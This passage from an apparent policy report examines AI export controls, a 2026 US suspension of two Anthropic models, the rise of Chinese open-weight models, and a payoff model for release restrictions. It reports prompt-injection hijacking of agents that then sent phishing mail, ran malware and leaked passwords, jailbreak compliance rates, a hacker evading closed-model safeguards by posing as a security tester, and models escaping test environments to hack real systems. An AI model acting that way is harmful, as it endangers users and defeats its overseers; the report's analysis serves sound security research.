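But customers on OpenRouter have mostly moved from one Chinese model to another. Individual models gain and lose popularity within weeks, while Chinese models as a group have led in token usage for 32 weeks in a row. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each have little power over these customers, because a developer that raised its prices would lose them to another. The Chinese government could still have some power over them if it restricted all of its developers at once.

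### Dependence on the next release

Sharma thinks the strongest hold on users is their need for the next version. They can keep a weight file forever, but it becomes less useful as other models improve, and they have to get a better one from some developer. The export controls that Beijing is reportedly considering would let it decide who gets the next version.

Meta's experience is a partial test of whether users can leave an open-weight model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception and published few models afterward. Users who needed something better went to DeepSeek, Qwen and others, so they relied on Meta's next release only until another company had a better model. A government with enough engineers can prepare to switch. Southeast Asia's main regional language models deliberately draw on both American and Chinese base models. If that stopped, Sharma would take it as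 a sign that adopters were becoming locked in.

The alternatives to Chinese models have improved. Lambert and Brand found that two American open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, drew far more downloads than is typical for new models of their size. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first week.

If Beijing stopped all publication now, users could keep the Chinese models they have. By Raschka's measurements, Ergo trails the best of these by about three months, so an American open-weight model would match them in roughly three months. After that, users running their own models would be six months behind the frontier instead of three. For most businesses that would be a nuisance, but much less serious than replacing a phone network.

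This fallback exists only while American companies are allowed to publish their weights. If the US restricted weight releases, anyone who wants to run a strong model on their own machines would be left with mostly Chinese suppliers, and a later Chinese restriction would hurt them much more. Restricting access to a closed model would not remove the fallback, but it could make customers less willing to rely on American hosted services.

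## What happened when two American models were switched off in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off paying customers' access to two American models, which was the most direct test so far of whether a restriction sends users to Chinese rivals. Anthropic had released both on June 9 as versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

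Fable 5 caught on quickly. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway that connects software to many developers' models. Within four days, its customers were sending 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best model, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

### The directive and its withdrawal

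At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied inside the country because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

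The directive still allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." It therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed to check users' nationality.

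The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a method, demonstrated by Amazon researchers, for getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company objected that other public models could already do what Fable 5 had done in the demonstration. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

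The administration signaled early that the ban might be short. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible," according to InfoQ (2026). Customers who believed this had a reason to wait, though nobody told them when the ban would end.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

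Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Until July 7, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

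### OpenAI's delayed launch

Meanwhile, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, were asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

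On June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners that the government had approved by name, according to The Next Web (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company presented this step as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, companies and defenders who needed them. The White House cleared the models for general release on July 9, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

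Any effect on trust should be larger among Anthropic's customers, who lost a product some of them had already built into their work, than among OpenAI's customers, who waited 13 days for a product they had never had.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai gave subscribers of its coding service its new model, GLM-5.2, on June 13, the day after the directive. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights on June 16 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai advertised "no regional limits." Z.ai also said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" or be open to withdrawal at any moment. Fortune (2026) read this as a clear reference to Anthropic.

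The timing was good for Z.ai, which may have brought the announcement forward. But GLM-5.2 must already have been close to release, because a model of that size takes a long time to train. It came out ten weeks after GLM-5.1, according to Louie in *TAI #210*.

GLM-5.2 would have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 11 points more than GLM-5.1, at the same price per token. Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Most hosts charged $4.40 for a million GLM-5.2 output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

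How much a customer saved by switching to GLM-5.2 depended on which model they had used before. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each needed a little over 40,000 tokens for a typical task in the index, so the saving per task was almost as large as the difference in price per token. GPT-5.5 needed only about 16,000 tokens. Its output cost about 48 cents per task, compared with about 19 cents for GLM-5.2, so it was about two and a half times as expensive per task, although its price per token was about seven times as high.

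On Vercel's gateway, GLM-5.2's daily tokens grew about 50-fold between June 16 and the end of the month, and the model ranked 11th in the last week. That growth is measured from launch day, when hardly anyone was using the model. The number of customers also grew much faster than the number of tokens, which suggests that many were only trying it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 launched on July 16, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Its daily volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, and it ranked eighth by the end of the month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). A strong new Chinese model could evidently climb that fast without an American shutdown.

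### Where Fable 5's users went

The best evidence on individual users comes from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 people who used Fable 5 in the few days before the directive. It tracked their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, on the website GitHub. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to its work naming the model that helped.

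| Period | Share of labeled pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 first available | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| July 2–15 | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the labeled work listed Opus 4.8. Most of these developers fell back on that model, which came from the same company and which the directive did not restrict.

A developer who left for GLM-5.2 would drop out of these percentages, because the label only appears on work done with Claude. Hua therefore also collected everything the developers published. Pull requests with a Claude label made up 16.5% of the total while Fable 5 was first available and 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before Fable 5 came out. The shutdown therefore seems to have ended a short burst of extra use without driving these developers away from Claude. The sample is small, since only 84 of the 253 developers active during the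 suspension published any labeled work.

They also had little reason to look further. Hua measured how often project owners accepted pull requests within seven days, and compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect. The measure is blunt, because over 90% of pull requests were accepted anyway, and in a sample of 2,019, the developers who wrote them had accepted 95% themselves. But the Fable 5 users also published slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before the launch (5.0 against 4.8).

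The 26.9% in July could reflect lost trust, but there are simpler explanations. Subscribers faced the temporary limit on Fable 5, Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and the July 4 holiday fell in the same two weeks. Another third of the labeled work in that period had a Claude label that didn't specify a model, and most of that came from one developer with a custom label.

Vercel's July figures look more worrying for Anthropic at first. Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

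A large share of new users in July wouldn't show that the early users had left. Suppose 100 teams used Fable 5 in its first four days and 1,000 used it in July. Even if all 100 came back, nine in ten of July's users would be new. Vercel would have to publish the share of June's teams that used the model again to show whether the early users returned. The steady volume suggests only that July's users sent the model less work, on average, than the early users had.

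### Chinese models before and after June 12

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, makes the most explicit case that the shutdown helped Chinese models. It breaks down OpenRouter's traffic by developer and concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share. The table combines the post's weekly figures separately for American and Chinese developers.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
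|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Z.ai gained 6.7 points, and the other four Chinese developers together lost more than that. The five had about two-thirds of the tokens both before and after the directive. Developers outside the table, which the post doesn't identify, grew from almost nothing to 4.8%. Even if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by less than four points in the month.

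The post also exaggerates Anthropic's loss by measuring it from the week of Fable 5's launch, when curiosity had pushed its share up. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost 1.5 points instead of 3.1, and it processed about a fifth more tokens because the whole platform was growing. The post is also wrong that Z.ai rose from zero. In its own daily figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total.

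Longer records also show open-weight models gaining before the directive. By June, Chinese models had led OpenRouter for months. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to 22.6% in June. Much of that rise came in May, and Vercel (2026) attributes it to customers finding in their own tests that the new V4 models were good enough for real work. By Vercel's count, open-weight models gained about nine percentage points a month between April and June, and seven in July, the first full month after the directive.

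Spending shows more clearly who took business from whom. On Vercel's gateway, where the figures value every request at list price, the shares were:

| Share of spending | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 13.3% | 16.1% | not given |
| Open-weight developers | under 4% | just under 4% | 8.6% |

When Anthropic's share fell in June, OpenAI's rose by nearly three points and the share of open-weight developers hardly moved. Spending on open-weight models jumped in July, with almost all of the increase going to Z.ai and Moonshot. But by then Anthropic had recovered, and most of the decline among the big American developers was at Google, whose models nobody had restricted.

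### What American businesses paid for

If Anthropic had lost many American customers because of the shutdown, the loss should appear in Ramp's spending data. The table gives the share of American businesses paying each company. The May figures are the June figures minus the change Ramp reported, and the July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

| Paying | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
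| Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |

Anthropic gained customers in June, the month of the shutdown, and again in July. The July figure is the better test, because a business that canceled in mid-June might already have paid for that month. Ramp also found that first-time buyers of AI still chose American developers.

Fable 5 sold slowly after its return. It made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. The government had held back both models, and Ramp attributes Fable 5's slow sales to its price, which was about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's.

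Ramp counts paying customers, though, so its figures miss any work that customers moved to GLM-5.2 while keeping their subscriptions. Its customers are also American, and the directive was aimed at foreigners. Foreign companies had more reason than American ones to think they could lose access again.

### What a proper comparison would need

All these figures compare June with the months around it, and too much else changed in June to attribute the differences to the shutdown. A better study would follow the same customers across suppliers and compare those who lost access to Fable 5 with similar customers who had never used it. Both groups could buy GLM-5.2 from the same day, so its launch would have little effect on the comparison.

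Suppose that, between May and August, the share paying for a Chinese model rose by ten percentage points among Fable 5's early users and by seven among customers who had only used Opus 4.8. The estimated effect of the shutdown would be the difference, three points. Researchers would still have to check that the share had been changing at the same rate in both groups before June, because people who are quick to try a new American model are probably quick to try new Chinese ones too.

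This design would measure the effect of losing the model but not all of the loss of trust, because customers who had never used Fable 5 also heard about the shutdown. To estimate the loss of trust, a study could compare foreign customers with American ones over a year or more. OpenRouter and Vercel would be well placed to run it because they see the same customers buy from many developers.

Nobody appears to have published such a study. Hua's has the right structure, with a comparison group and a check on earlier trends, but it measures developers' output, not their choice of supplier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) looks at four earlier American measures, from the CHIPS Act of August 2022 to the chip controls of December 2024. It compares how often people copied AI projects and other projects on GitHub in the weeks around each measure. But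 those measures mostly concerned chips and took no model away from anyone. The study also uses the time of day to assign activity to China or the United States, which is a rough guide to where people live.

### A short outage or a lasting loss of trust

The outage itself did little visible damage. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester, which expected limited losses because Fable 5 had been on sale for only 72 hours and companies had not yet built much on it. A shutdown of Opus 4.8, which many more people relied on, would have been more disruptive.

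Effects on trust take longer to appear. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and without any remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a country that produces models can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They think few countries could train leading models of their own, and they advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own infrastructure, keep open-weight models as a hedge and pool resources with neighbors.

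Companies got similar advice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called the episode a regulatory "kill-switch" that was no longer theoretical, and recommended that buyers review their suppliers' exposure to export controls. TrueFoundry warned about depending on one model from one provider, though it has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells software for managing several.

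A company that follows this advice can add a Chinese model as a backup and keep paying for Claude, so Anthropic's revenue would barely change. The next shutdown could then move far more work to Chinese models, because customers would already have tested them. Foreign satellite buyers took years to design American parts out of their products after 1999, so two months of steady sales are weak evidence that trust survived.

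Anthropic may have caused some of the damage to its own reputation. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked posts on Hacker News and Reddit and found that anger at the government peaked on June 12. By July 2, posters were criticizing Anthropic more than the government, largely over the usage cap and the filter that came with Fable 5's return. People who post on these sites are not typical customers, but their complaints suggest that users can leave after a restriction for reasons the government did not intend.

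### Closed models and published weights

The directive restricted access to two closed models, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on releasing weights. When a government stops a developer from publishing weights, it affects people who want to run their own copy, but nobody loses a working service. None of the June figures measure what people who wanted their own copy did.

The shutdown did give more customers a reason to want their own copy of a model. By June 17, OpenRouter listed nine providers selling GLM-5.2. Anyone could also download the weights, although at 1.51 terabytes few would have had the machines to run them. Anthropic published no weights for Fable 5, so its customers had no other host to turn to when the company switched it off.

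## What security a release restriction buys

Anthropic's measured loss of business from the June shutdown was small, but a restriction that loses little business is still pointless if it prevents little harm. Because other developers are only months behind, a restriction can only delay attackers from getting a capability, and the delay is worth as much as the harm they would have done in the meantime.

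### A simple payoff model

Suppose the United States withholds a model, and a Chinese developer will publish an equally capable one some months later. A rough formula for the security benefit is:

benefit = harm per month × lag × marginal share

The harm per month is the damage attackers would do each month with the model if they could get it. The marginal share is the fraction of that damage they could not do with other models and tools. Multiplying the two gives the model's marginal risk per month, and the lag is the number of months the restriction prevents that risk.

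If releasing a model would allow 10 units of harm a month, a rival needs six months to catch up, and 60% of that harm would be impossible without the model, restricting release prevents 10 × 6 × 0.6 = 36 units. A unit could be a million dollars of losses or a day of disruption at a hospital. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter.

| Situation | Harm per month | Lag in months | Marginal share | Benefit |
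|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 6 | 60% | 36 |
| Lost sales speed up the rival by a month | 10 | 5 | 60% | 30 |
| Withholding slows copying by two months | 10 | 8 | 60% | 48 |
| Another company sells a nearly equal model | 10 | 6 | 10% | 6 |
| A better open-weight model is already public | 10 | 0 | any | 0 |

If customers leave and their money brings the rival's model forward by a month, the restriction prevents a sixth less harm. For a single model, the restriction would prevent no harm only if lost sales brought the rival's model forward by the full six months.

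The loss can be larger over a series of models. If the rival stays a month closer, every later restriction prevents harm for one month less. Suppose a later model could cause 50 units of harm a month. Withholding it would prevent 180 units with a lag of six months but only 150 with a lag of five, and that difference of 30 would cancel the first restriction's entire gain. A government that expects to lose ground each time it restricts a model may therefore do better to allow the release of mildly dangerous models and restrict only the most dangerous.

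The formula leaves out what is lost by withholding a model, such as revenue and the good that ordinary users would have done with it. It also counts only harm from release, though a company can withhold a model and still lose control of it in-house. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

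### Where market share comes in

The formula does not include market share. Chinese models could grow from a tenth of the world market to half without changing the harm per month, the lag or the marginal share. A criminal with a downloaded model can do the same damage however many other people use it. Market share affects security only indirectly, through the rival's revenue, the safeguards on the models people use instead, and foreign dependence on the rival.

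Revenue can shorten the lag, as in the example where the benefit falls from 36 to 30. It is unclear how much it does so now, because Chinese developers are short of chips and earn nothing from people who run their models on American servers.

Safeguards affect a model's own users. An AI agent that reads emails and web pages can be hijacked, meaning that it follows instructions an attacker has planted there. CAISI, the testing center at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried such attacks on agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 version of R1. NIST reports that these agents were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

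Suppose 1,000 companies move their agents from an American model to a weaker-defended one after a shutdown, and each would have had a 0.5% chance a year of a damaging hijack on the American model. If switching makes a hijack 12 times as likely, the expected number of incidents rises from five to 60 a year. The 55 extra incidents would count against the restriction, even though none of the companies meant any harm.

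R1-0528 is an old model, though, and the gap seems to have narrowed. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded. When testers kept refining their attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed models. A company that moved to GLM-5.2 in June 2026 took a much smaller risk than one that had moved to R1-0528 a year earlier.

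Foreign dependence is hard to measure on the same scale as cyberattacks. Beijing gains some influence over a government that relies on Chinese developers for its next model, even without a cyberattack. That influence is limited as long as other suppliers publish models nearly as good.

### A weak open model and a strong closed one

A release restriction can add a lot of security or none, depending on the model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, an attacker who wanted a model to run privately could have downloaded the better Chinese one. The restriction would not have delayed the attacker, so it would have added almost no security.

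Restricting a model that is weaker overall would still add a little security, because the model might be better at one dangerous task, such as some part of biology, or small enough to run on a cheaper machine. Testers can check for either before release. But the restriction would also remove a fallback for people who want to run their own models without depending on China.

Withholding the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the public from stripping out their safeguards. No open-weight model equals either one, so this protection lasts until open-weight models catch up. Customers lose little, because they can still use the hosted services.

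A law against publishing those weights would change little today, since Anthropic and OpenAI already keep them private for business reasons. Theft is the more likely way to lose them. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without its safeguards, and could use it for months before anyone published an equally capable model. Better security against theft therefore protects the same benefit as a weight restriction, without losing customers.

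The security benefit of the June directive is less clear-cut because it restricted access to a hosted service. A hosted model already has safeguards, so the restriction prevents only the harm that would get past them. With the harm and marginal share from the starting example, the 19-day shutdown (about 0.6 months) would have prevented about 4 units of harm. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things, which would make the figure smaller. The more lasting gain was probably the new filter that Anthropic built before Fable 5 returned.

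### What attackers can already do

Good studies of marginal risk are scarce. A January 2024 RAND study compared teams planning a fictional biological attack with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. NTIA published its review of open weights six months later. Models have improved so much since then that neither is a good guide to the marginal risk of the best ones today.

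*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. His prompts were vague and he carelessly left his own résumé among the files, but the models researched the targets, looked for weaknesses and wrote much of the attack code.

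Both models were closed, and their safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He had presented the work as authorized security testing, and Uren points out that a model can't distinguish legitimate testing from crime without knowing who is asking and why. Uren also thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. For this kind of attack, a newly released model adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do.

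The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defending their computers, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC described the change on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were pairing programs that security testers had built to automate break-ins with "cheap, capable open models" or with closed-model access bought from illegal resellers. The program attracting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

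This is the best evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it doesn't show that releasing them created a new kind of attack. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. An exposed password that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. The NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so a limit on publishing weights might have prevented only some of them.

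Cost helps explain why attackers would choose open models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at the prices the institute used in July. At those prices, $1,000 would buy about 12 attempts with Opus and 840 with V4 Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, and V4 Pro didn't get as far into the network, but in simple attacks on many targets the number of attempts may matter more than how far each one gets.

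Open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the institute got it to comply by asking again a few times. NIST found that when testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build attack code or carry out offensive operations.

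### What only the strongest models can do

The marginal share is higher for the hardest attacks. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models succeeded more than twice as often.

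For that comparison, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The gap therefore shows roughly what attackers would gain if someone published or stole the American weights, but overstates what they would gain from a normal account. CAISI calls the results preliminary because they rest on a small set of tests.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models recently solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which had no planted flaw for them to find. On December 1, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organizations to install security fixes within hours and expose fewer of their systems to the internet. A model with this ability could cause more harm per month than the models criminals use now, and few of those criminals could get the same ability elsewhere.

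The formula would be more realistic if it treated the two kinds of attack separately. Suppose 7 of the 10 units of monthly harm come from routine attacks, with a marginal share of 10%, and 3 come from advanced attacks, with a marginal share of 90%. The restriction would prevent 0.7 + 2.7 = 3.4 units a month, or about 20 over six months. Almost 80% of the benefit would come from preventing advanced attacks. If so, a restriction makes sense mainly for models that can do something dangerous that public models can't.

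Six months is a reasonable middle value for the lag in hacking ability, though estimates vary. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Most other estimates of the lag in general ability are shorter.

### Whether defenders use the time

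A delay prevents more harm if defenders prepare during it. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with the strongest closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. In the starting example, attackers could cause 6 extra units of harm a month. If early access let defenders cut that harm by a quarter for a year after the rival's model came out, it would prevent 18 units on top of the 36 prevented by the delay itself.

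Several programs are meant to provide this head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave chosen organizations early access to Claude Mythos. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, an initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software more secure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that advanced AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

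Software makers seem to be finding and fixing more flaws. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that, as of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

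These counts can't show how much of the improvement came from early access, because researchers also use open-weight models and closed models that anyone can buy to find flaws, and Horne did not separate these sources. A better test would compare software whose makers had early access with similar software whose makers did not, and count the flaws each group fixed before attackers used them.

Early access to a stronger model can help defenders find flaws, but every organization that runs the software still has to install the fix, and early access does little for those that don't. The attacks that the NCSC described three weeks after Horne's speech mostly didn't depend on newly discovered flaws. They succeeded against organizations that had neglected basic precautions, and the agency thought good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

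Attackers may also gain more from AI than defenders in the short run. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, has warned that automated defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defensive program that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes damage. Defenders may therefore take longer than attackers to start using a new model, and so need more of the lag.

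Defenders who write widely used software probably gain the most, because one fix can protect millions of people. Restricting a model while giving them access makes good use of the lag. A restriction that also cuts them off, as the June directive did to all of Mythos 5's users for two weeks, wastes part of that lag.

### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced several measures, which are easy to confuse because they delay different things:

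| Measure | What it delays |
|---|---|
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Customers' use, until misuse filters improve |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Full use by Anthropic's own staff, during more testing |
| Pretraining of the next model put off by at least six weeks, to January | The model's existence |
| Experimental 14-day wait after training each new frontier model | Its use in research on stronger models |

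Only the pause on general release is a release restriction in the usual sense. Amodei wrote that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that the pause had pushed back some launches. Johnson describes the six-week delay as applying to the release of a finished model, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it applies to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

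By the formula, the release pause adds little security while a competitor sells a model of about the same strength without comparable safeguards, because the marginal share is then small. It adds more if the withheld model can do something no public model can, or if competitors also hold back. Amodei hopes they will, and describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and customers reward a company for responsible behavior and its competitors then copy it.

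The pause may also help if the new filters work, because they would reduce harm from the hosted model for as long as it is sold. They would not reduce harm from an equally capable open-weight model released later.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can spend the time improving the methods it will use in January.

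In the starting example, a delay of three days, or a tenth of a month, avoids 0.6 units of harm. However, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose the extra security lowers the chance that someone steals the weights from 10% to 5%, and a theft would cause the full 36 units of harm. The expected benefit is then 1.8 units, three times the benefit of the postponement. Both numbers are small, but the benefit from security would grow with the power of the model.

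Lifland's group expects more from the 14-day wait. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. These estimates concern how fast AI improves itself, so they can't be compared directly with a delay in criminals' access to a finished model.

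Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right about the lead over Chinese companies, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, it uses up almost none. Both estimates can hold if rivals measure the gap by release dates and the forecasters measure it by what developers know how to build.

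### The case for and against irreversible release

The strongest argument against publishing weights is that nobody can undo it. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer can fix the mistake in a closed model but not in an open-weight one. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection because, as AISI points out, anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

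Permanence also makes open weights more useful. AISI lists as one benefit that users can build on a model no supplier can change or withdraw. Fable 5's customers lacked that assurance in June. Users can also keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, paying only for computing. Some safety research needs the weights too, including part of AISI's own.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* against proposals to restrict American access to Chinese open-weight models. It says restrictions would hurt American startups most and make the models harder for American researchers to inspect, while leaving them available to everyone else. The testing of Kimi K3 supports the point about inspection. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests on it because of how it was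 hosted, and Moonshot published the weights afterward.

The organization also cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 94% and 8% in NIST's tests, or with users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards altogether. But the hacker who got so much help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shows that closed models' safeguards can also fail in practice, so the difference in actual misuse may be smaller than the difference in tests.

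Uren goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." In his view, governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into strengthening their own and private companies' systems. He is probably right about where things are heading, but a delay of a few months still gives organizations some time to strengthen their systems, which helps if they use it.

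How much it matters that a release can't be undone also depends on what rivals do. Suppose an American company mistakenly publishes a model that causes 6 units of marginal harm a month. If a Chinese developer would have published an equally capable one six months later, the release does 36 units of harm in total, because after that attackers would have had the ability anyway. If nobody else would have published one for three years, it does 216. Permanence is therefore a weaker argument for restriction while Chinese developers keep publishing strong models a few months behind American ones. It would become much stronger if Beijing adopted the export controls on weights that it is reportedly considering, since an American release could then be the only source of a dangerous ability for years.

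## What governments could do besides restricting alone

A government that withholds a model can also offer an alternative to the customers it turns away, or try to persuade its rival to withhold models too. American officials and legislators have suggested both, but few of their ideas have gone further than a bill or a series of meetings.

### Paying for American open-weight models

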